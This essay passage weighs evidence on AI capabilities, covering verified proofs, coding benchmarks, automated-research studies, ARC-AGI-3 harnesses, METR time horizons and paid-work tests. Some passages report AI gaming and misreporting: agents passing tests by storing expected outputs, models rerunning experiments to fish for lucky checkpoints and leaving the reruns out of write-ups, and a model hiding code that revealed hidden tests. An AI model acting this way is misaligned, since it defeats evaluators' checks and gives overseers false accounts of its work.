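Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that people in the industry increasingly let AI systems write the tests and check the code too. If the same misunderstanding shapes both the program and its tests, nearly every program with that fault will pass. At f = 100%, the formula gives p, so the loop has made no improvement.

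Tests can also reject right answers. OpenAI found this problem in coding benchmarks that take their tests from real projects, where programmers often write tests that confirm one particular change and reject other valid solutions. A checker that rejected 30% of right answers and passed no wrong ones would lower the 88% to 77%.

### When the tries aren't independent

A coding agent sees what went wrong in its earlier tries, so its later drafts should be better. If its chance of success started at 10% and rose by 5 percentage points with each try, it would succeed within 5 tries 68% of the time, compared with 41% if the chance stayed at 10%.

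*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a search of this kind, in which models proposed ways to train other models, software tested them, and the results guided later proposals. The search found a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one. That is impressive, but this comparison doesn't show how much the feedback helped, which would require comparing the search with the same number of unguided proposals.

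Independence can also fail in the other direction. A 10% success rate may mean that a model always solves ten tasks in a hundred and never solves the other ninety. Giving it twenty tries at each task would then leave the rate at 10%, because it would repeat the same mistakes every time.

An agent can also learn about the checker instead of the task. For example, it could pass all three age tests with a program that stores the three dates and their expected outputs. In the formula, f rises as the agent learns which wrong answers will pass.

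### A proof of 17 million lines

For a well-designed proof checker, f is practically zero. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a small program called the kernel verifies that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had produced it with the company's model Claude.

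The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. They applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier for proofs written by AI:

- the statement of the theorem says what mathematicians mean by it
- the code compiles
- the code proves that exact statement
- the proof is valid

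The first of these needs human judgment, because a flawless proof of a subtly wrong statement would be worthless. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted definition of the hypothesis. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit the proof. People had to judge only this two-line definition, and computers could check the rest. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) logs the results for all 175,187 of its files.

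Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked. One of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof was Breitner's own, which comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

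A checker like this can catch errors long before a proof is finished. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. Without checks, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.9^1,000, or effectively zero. If the model can test each step and retry the ones that fail, it needs an average of about 1.1 tries per step, or roughly 1,111 in all. The office renovations failed because they had no such check, and one unnoticed mistake ruined the whole project.

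Lean checks whether each step of a proof is valid, not whether it is useful. Someone still had to find an approach that worked, which mathematicians had failed to do for this problem since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof isn't evidence of what Claude would have done alone. But patient guessing would not have produced it, and the ideas did not come from Lean. Lean also can't check whether an explanation is illuminating, and the ideas were unclear at first. Two days after the release, KIberblick noted that nobody had yet understood the proof.

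OpenAI trusted unread work in a more ordinary setting, the design of its AI chip, Jalapeño. Brockman told Stratechery that about a month before a deadline, a model had found improvements to the design. The engineers knew these were correct and chose to spend the time getting more of them rather than studying them. When they finally read the changes, they found several that had been on their own list but that they would never have got round to.

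They could do this because they write their hardware designs so that software can verify them. The story comes only from Brockman, who gave no figures, but if it is accurate, the model saved the engineers a lot of work. The episode is weaker evidence of invention than the Riemann proof, because the engineers had already thought of many of the same improvements.

### Code that passes its tests

Most software has no specification as exact as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In remarks that The Next Web summarizes, Marcus distinguishes code that passes the tests it was given from code that is also secure, well organized and easy to maintain. A computer can check in seconds whether code passes its tests, but it takes an experienced engineer to judge those other qualities.

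SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects and checks each solution with automated tests. By May 2026 one model had scored 93.9%. Import AI treats the benchmark as a reliable proxy for general coding ability.

Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI solutions without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had actually adopted. Some of the rejected AI solutions were merely untidy, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

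The result shows that the tests are a poor substitute for a maintainer's review, and that a score of 93.9% doesn't mean projects would adopt 93.9% of the code. It doesn't show that AI can't satisfy a maintainer. The models tested dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may do better. The tested models also had only one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's objections and try again.

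### Research, where the checker is weaker still

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked the models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method of post-training, the further training that a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. Sol's method slowed training down, and after accounting for this, it achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

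The models could measure their results, but the measurements were noisy. Both models reran almost identical training runs, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model being trained that happened to score well. The formula for repeated tries also applies to flukes. If chance makes a useless method look good 5% of the time, 20 reruns will produce at least one apparent success 64% of the time. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

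Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried the same but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. This was a single task, and the gap could be smaller or larger on another.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks with no built-in score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted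 that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had feedback from AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A failed test in the age program shows which input went wrong and what the answer should have been, but a review that calls an experiment unconvincing leaves the author to think of a better one. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

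Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew a machine had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, the pattern recurred when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reached a much more favourable result. It used eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data. The model under test decided which experiments to run, and a separate agent wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, typically needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score, though the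 margin of error is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times).

A newer model explains only part of the contrast. Opus 4.8, whose two papers the experts rejected, nearly matched the best experts in TasteVal, with 0.84 times their efficiency. The more important difference is probably that every TasteVal problem came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. It may also make the models look worse relative to people than they are, since the experts always had the score.

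Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality. None of the 540 solutions they classified contained a component that didn't already exist in the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. Problems like these evidently reward skilful combination of known methods, so they can't show whether a model is able to invent new ones.

### Is 80% of the code 80% of the way?

In spring 2026, Brockman said that AI wrote about 80% of OpenAI's code. The Next Web explains that this could mean AI produced 80% of the lines, or only that it played some part in 80% of the work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a figure of 90% for his company in 2025.

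Even an exact count of lines would be a poor measure of how much human work AI had taken over. If a team keeps writing 1,000 lines a week and AI adds 9,000 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 90% of the code but has replaced none of the team's work.

Writing code is also only part of developing software or doing research. If coding takes 40% of the time on a project and AI writes all the code instantly, the project still takes 60% as long as before, so it goes about 1.7 times as fast. *Technical primer*, a guide that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, describes agents that write code and carry out experiments while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. AI researchers predicted roughly this division of labour in interviews for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), where they expected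 engineering to be easier to automate than having ideas.

The best reason to take the share of code seriously is that AI research may consist largely of programming. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* asks readers to assume that much of it is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". If so, AI that writes code well will speed up the development of better AI. Some evidence for this comes from a study by the evaluation group METR, summarized in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The study estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

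A doubling is a large effect, though far smaller than one might guess from hearing that AI writes nine-tenths of the code. It also concerns how fast the field is moving, which doesn't show how far the field is from AGI. A company whose AI wrote all its code could still be close to AGI or a long way from it.

### Where the loop runs out

When a computer can check whether a goal has been met and each attempt takes few resources, AI systems can now produce results that no person had achieved. This ability has to count under any definition of AGI based on work, because much of programming and some of engineering and mathematics is work of this kind.

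The loop could cover only work where someone or something can recognize a good result fairly quickly and failed attempts do little harm, so its reach depends partly on things outside the model. A surgeon can't perform the same operation 20 times and keep the best outcome, and a company may wait years to find out whether it hired the right manager. A simulated patient would allow any number of attempts, but the simulation would then be the checker, and it could pass an operation that fails on real patients.

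AI might eventually supply the missing checkers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably distinguish good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train AI to do much better research. The reviewers in their experiment correctly rejected both papers, but the experiment included no good paper, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

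An agent may also learn nothing lasting from correcting its code. After fixing the age program, it could make the same mistake the next day unless its harness had saved a note. Even repeated practice doesn't always help. Epoch AI found that three leading models got no better at a complex game over 30 plays.

These systems also didn't choose what to work on. The Riemann hypothesis had been an open problem since 1859, and people supplied all the research questions. Bennett's artificial scientist would have to find its own questions, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that picking problems worth solving is a significant part of research that their test doesn't measure.

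## What does learning from feedback in an unfamiliar setting show?

A coding agent usually starts with a clear goal, and its tests show when an attempt has failed. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games released in March 2026, has no instructions or stated goal. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal from what happens when it acts. The games come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, and they apply his definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

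The two earlier versions were static puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Models trained only to predict text did badly however large they were, but OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, did much better in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) required longer chains of reasoning, and ARC Prize's *Results* shows GPT-6 at 95% by September 2026. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) suspects that models had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A version of Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor the test.

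### How the games work

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. The instructions tell it only that it is playing a game and should win. After each move, it sees the new screen and the number of the level it has reached. The opening of an invented game might go like this:

1. The agent presses the first key, and a blue square moves left. It guesses that the keys steer the square.
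2. It steers the square into a yellow bar. The bar vanishes, and a gap opens in a grey wall.
3. It goes through the gap and touches a white ring. The level number rises, so touching the ring is probably the goal.
4. The second level has two yellow bars, and touching them in the wrong order closes the gap again. The agent has to revise its idea of what the bars do.

The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", so only basic ideas about objects, space, movement and purposeful behaviour should help.

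The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each level, the scorer divides a human action count by the agent's count and squares the result. If the human count is 10, the scores are:

| Agent's actions | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |

To save money, the Foundation stops a run when the agent has used five times the human count on a level. Later levels carry more weight in the score because they combine what the agent should have learned in earlier ones. In a five-level game, the last level is worth a third of the marks and the first a fifteenth.

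The human count originally came from the second-best tester. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded lucky runs, so in April the Foundation switched to the median among people who finished the level, to reflect more typical play.

The squaring makes the percentages easy to misread. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human count would score about 63%, but an agent that played some games perfectly and failed at others might get the same score. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is on a different scale, as The Decoder pointed out at the launch. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official results.

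### Astra's result

The best model scored 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Four months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. In another run with the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. On average, it used about half as many actions as the median human.

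The human standard is higher than it sounds because the median covers only people who finished the level. If four of ten testers finish, the median lies between the second and third best of the ten. Astra's results contradicted the Foundation's expectation that models would need far more exploration than people even when they won. On Chollet's view of intelligence, this matters a great deal because Astra became skilled at unfamiliar games after very little experience of them.

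An action count leaves out thinking, though. An agent may consider thousands of possible moves before making one, and the count includes only the move it makes. The run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted.

The score also leaves out prior knowledge, the other term in Chollet's denominator. The private games differ from the public ones, and no developer could have trained on them directly. But a company could generate thousands of roughly similar games and train a model on those. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did. The Foundation calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to discount it, but a high score doesn't show whether it occurred.

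ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. Its reasons are that the games have a narrow format, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal that somebody designed. Someone starting a new job, by contrast, has to cope with colleagues who change their minds and with goals that nobody has fully worked out.

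Other models soon caught up, and by November Google and Anthropic each had one above 97%. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, its tasks will require new ideas, not just known ones, to address what the organizers call the "invention gap". ARC Prize says it is also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself.

### Did the model do it, or the harness?

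The two headline scores for Astra come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The choice of harness changed the score by about 36 percentage points at the maximum setting and 45 at the lower one.

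OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely cause in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It kept a record of moves with brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest parts. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of deleting its beginning.

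| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning and history preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum reasoning) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the adapter's advantage over the standard harness may come from how it handles the history rather than from preserved reasoning. With Astra's reasoning switched off, the adapter still scored 96.7%, against 35.2% for the standard harness. This explanation assumes that the setting leaves no private reasoning to preserve.

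The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role, because Sol had the same two aids and scored only 38.3% on easier games. An adapter that stores a model's thoughts can't supply good ones. But the harness does affect comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 when both scores come from the right-hand column and loses to it in the standard harness. (ARC Prize's table doesn't show how Fable 5.2 got its 97.7%, but it was presumably with an adapter.) Anyone asking which model is more intelligent therefore has to specify the harness.

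Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, and they point out that the human brain is also made of interacting parts. Nobody tests a person's reasoning with their memory removed. Burnell and colleagues also want people and machines to work under the same conditions, which supports testing with the adapter here. The human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, and a person who kept only a written note after each move would surely play worse.

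ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to test every company's model the same way, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to win by choosing for itself what to write down. That ability is reasonable to test, but it is narrower than the ability to learn a new game, which the adapter's score measures better.

The objection is stronger when the harness contains somebody's knowledge of the task. Researchers hired by the Foundation built harnesses while they could see only three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Foundation took this as evidence that success with a specially engineered harness doesn't carry over to new games, let alone to other kinds of task. By contrast, OpenAI already used the two settings in its adapter in ChatGPT and its coding agent, and neither setting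 contains anything about these games.

Sometimes the model builds part of the harness itself. In a third setup, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one to predict patrols, and one to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize rightly treats this as a result for the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no computer or even a scratch pad. The model should still get credit for the software it wrote during the test.

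### Learning a game and remembering it

Astra learned each game while playing it, and it had to use what it learned on earlier levels to do well on later ones. This is adaptation within a task. Continual learning would also require Astra to retain what it learned and use it in later tasks, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

The Foundation also tried to make each game of little help with the next. It treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. This is a good way to keep developers from preparing for the test, but it also removes most of what a continual learner could carry over from one game to another.

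The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes, so Astra's result provides little evidence about long-term memory storage, which the AGI score tests over days.

### Are notes a form of memory?

A system without lasting memory can compensate by taking in very long texts, searching stored records or writing notes to read later. Hendrycks and colleagues call the first two "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. Brockman accepts notes as memory as long as the whole system learns.

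This dispute is partly about definitions. The AGI score's memory test bars external tools, so a notes file would earn no points even if it worked perfectly. An experiment could show whether notes do what memory does in people, but not whether such a file should count.

There are good reasons to doubt that taking notes can replace learning from experience. Whoever writes a note has to guess what will matter later. After a meeting, an agent might record that a client wants the report by Friday but leave out that the client seemed worried about costs, which turns out to matter in the next meeting. A person may remember the worry without trying to. Some skills are also hard to put into words, such as telling from an engine's sound that it needs attention. And as notes pile up, the right one becomes harder to find.

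Astra's two scores are some evidence for these doubts. Its notes in the standard harness were unusually good, and ARC Prize describes a compact shorthand it invented for positions, rules and plans. But it still scored much higher when the adapter preserved more than the notes did. Perhaps better notes would close the gap. The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard harness.

In Brockman's favour, people use notes too. A lawyer who returns to a case after a year reads the file, and nobody concludes that the lawyer can't learn. Unlike human memory, notes can be checked for mistakes and given to a thousand copies of the same model at once. Retraining the network after each task can also damage old skills.

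But the lawyer also gets better at law over the years in ways that aren't written down in any file. Brockman told Stratechery that as a young programmer he was struck by Alan Turing's idea of a "child machine", which a teacher would instruct with rewards and punishments. A child taught this way retains what it learns without having to reread its lessons. The dispute depends on whether a system with notes can get the same benefit by other means.

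### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could build 40 new games that look different but share a set of hidden rules, and have several groups play them one after another, with days' worth of unrelated work between games. Copies of the same model would form the first four groups.

| Group | What it keeps from earlier games |
|---|---|
| Fresh start | Nothing |
| Notes | Files that the model wrote itself |
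| Full record | Everything it saw and did, with a search tool |
| Retrained | Changes to the network made after each game |
| People | Their own memory, with notebooks for half of them |

The main measure would be how many actions each group needs in the fortieth game compared with the first. Different players would get the games in different orders, so that the effect of having easy games at the end couldn't be mistaken for learning. The groups of models would also get equal amounts of computing, including what they use for retraining or reading notes.

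Three additions would test the doubts about notes:

- After the twentieth game, one of the shared rules changes, so old notes become misleading.
- Some later games depend on a detail that seemed unimportant when it first appeared.
- Some require a skill that is hard to describe, such as judging from its shape which of two towers will fall first.

Suppose people go from 200 actions in the first game to 60 in the last. If the notes group goes from 200 to 65 and copes with all three additions, Brockman's view would look right, and "contortion" would be a poor name for a method that works. If the notes group improves for ten games and then stalls at 150 while the retrained group keeps improving, Hendrycks and colleagues would have the better case. If neither group improves, the problem may be how the model learns rather than where it stores the results. It is also quite possible that notes would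 work well for rules and badly for skills.

The fresh-start group is needed to tell whether a system learned from the earlier games or was already good at this kind of game.

### Evidence from 2026

Several results from 2026 cover parts of this experiment. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that learns during a game only through the text in its context window and its own files. It tests guesses about the rules with short batches of moves, then records the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The files remain available when the text outgrows that window. The agent used an openly available model on a single graphics processor, with no internet access, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC Prize contest.

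Written notes can evidently support a lot of learning within a game. But Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices together, so one would have to run the same agent without the notes to find out how much they contributed.

Faisal reports that another team, Alexis Fox and co-authors, won first place for the best paper with a method that gives the model a complete history of what it saw and did, and lets it search that history with code. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably call this a contortion. Unlike with notes, the model doesn't have to decide in advance what to keep, but it still has to know what to look for.

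Both methods were for learning within one game. Epoch AI came closer to testing continual learning, and found that three leading models got no better at a complex game over 30 plays. This was an easier test than the 40 games would be, because the models didn't have to carry a lesson from one game to another. A person would normally improve over 30 plays, so the result counts against the view that current systems already learn as people do. But the test covered only one game, and the three models' failure doesn't rule out that better notes could fix the problem.

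## What does finishing long tasks and paid work show?

The ARC-AGI-3 games take people a few minutes each. Much paid work takes days, and early mistakes can ruin later work. A system that could finish most such work by itself would come close to meeting the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, whatever it scored on tests of separate mental abilities. Researchers have therefore measured the length of the tasks AI can finish and whether a client or employer would accept the results.

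### How METR measures a time horizon

The evaluation group METR introduced the best-known measure in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Contractors with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task as fast as they can. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
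2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Solving a thousand one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work.

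The curve has roughly this form, where t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b)

If the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is 70 minutes, b is about 0.6, and the curve gives these predictions:

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 99% |
| 18 minutes | 90% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
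| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The 99% figure shows how much requiring higher reliability can shorten the horizon, but it isn't a measurement. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the results.

### The newest figures

In September 2026, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？*, a Chinese article on whether GPT-6 is AGI, gave the two numbers from that example in a passage about Astra. They almost certainly belong to an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra of METR puts that model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and METR first estimated its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes.

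Astra's own figure is higher. METR published new estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these estimates show Astra finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. In early 2025, the horizon of a leading model, OpenAI's o3, was about 110 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the doubling time since 2019 at seven months.

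Long horizons are hard to measure because few of the tasks are long enough. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours from that set unreliable. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that human completion times are more often guesses for long tasks. The November update includes longer tasks, which should help, but their lengths are also estimates.

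The choice of statistical method also affects the measured horizons. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a bug or using a forbidden strategy. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

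The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

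Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, its progress may not be steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose with length again. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

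### Why half the time isn't enough

Small risks of error build up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of finishing the task.

This calculation is too simple to describe METR's results. If a system with a 12-hour horizon faced the same small risk of failure in every minute of work, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly four hours and 10% of the time on 40-hour tasks. METR's figures are 70 minutes and 33%. Failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks. METR observed this with GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

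Employers often can't tell in advance which tasks an AI will fail, so someone has to check its work. Suppose an AI succeeds half the time at a task that takes a person 12 hours, and a person redoes the work from scratch when the AI fails. If checking takes 2 hours, the person spends an average of 2 + (0.5 × 12) = 8 hours per task, which saves a third of the time. If checking takes 6 hours, the average is 12 and the AI saves nothing. At 80% success, the averages would be 4.4 and 8.4 hours.

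### Tests built from paid work

METR chose its tasks partly because software can score them. Other tests start from work that people have been paid for.

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons, and by March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. As of late October, OpenAI had not reported a score for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

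The 83% figure comes from tasks that include full instructions and the necessary files, and the AI delivers its answer once. A real lawyer would also have to find out what the client wanted, ask for the missing contract and redo the brief when the client changed their mind. The figure therefore doesn't by itself show that AI already matches professionals at most economically valuable work.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, gave a very different result. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. The average project took the freelancer almost 29 hours and cost over $600. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time passed on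 2.5% of the projects.

That score is more than a year old and much too low to describe current systems. The contrast with GDPval is still informative, because the two results came out within weeks of each other. The freelance projects were about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, and many required sound, video or three-dimensional models, which the agents of 2025 handled badly. An otherwise good animation also earned nothing if its file was corrupted.

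Astra's scores on three newer tests lie between those extremes. The AGI Society lists 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, all reported by OpenAI.

- **OSWorld 2.0** has an agent operate ordinary software on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an average of about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes and a score of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Agents' Last Exam** collects long professional tasks from many industries.
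- **AutomationBench**, from the software company Zapier, sets office chores that cross several business programs, such as updating a customer's record and then notifying the right salesperson. The agent has to discover which functions to use, obey company rules and ignore misleading records. Only the final state of the data counts.

The last of these is hard mostly because a job that is nearly right scores zero. An agent that updates the record but notifies the wrong person has failed. If a typical task on each test involved 20 independent decisions (an invented number), Astra's three scores would correspond to success rates of 98.4%, 97.4% and 95.7% per decision. A difference of less than 3 points per decision would then produce a 31-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. The same arithmetic suggests that a low score could rise quickly, and that an agent that looks competent at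 each step can still leave a company's records wrong more often than not.

Epoch AI tried the most direct test by giving models its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of benchmark scores. One small research organization isn't representative of employers, but its staff knew exactly what good work looked like, which the judges of a general benchmark often can't know.

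### Why 80% of the tasks isn't 80% of the value

Suppose a surveyor charges $1,000 to inspect a house and write a report. The inspection takes 2 hours and the report takes 8. An AI then learns to write the report instantly and at no cost, which automates 80% of the work.

| Who does the work | Surveys in a 40-hour week | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyor alone | 4 | $4,000 |
| AI alone | 0 | $0 |
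| Surveyor and AI | 20 | $20,000 |
| Surveyor and AI, with 2 hours to check each report | 10 | $10,000 |

The AI can multiply a surveyor's output by up to five if there are enough buyers and the price holds, but on its own it produces nothing anyone would buy, because nobody has inspected the house. Neither figure is 80%. Further improvement in report writing would not increase output, since the 2 hours in the house now limit the number of surveys.

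Economists call tasks like these complements, because each is worth more when the others are done well. If the job were instead to translate ten unrelated letters, an AI that could translate eight would deliver about 80% of the value. Most jobs probably fall between the letters and the survey.

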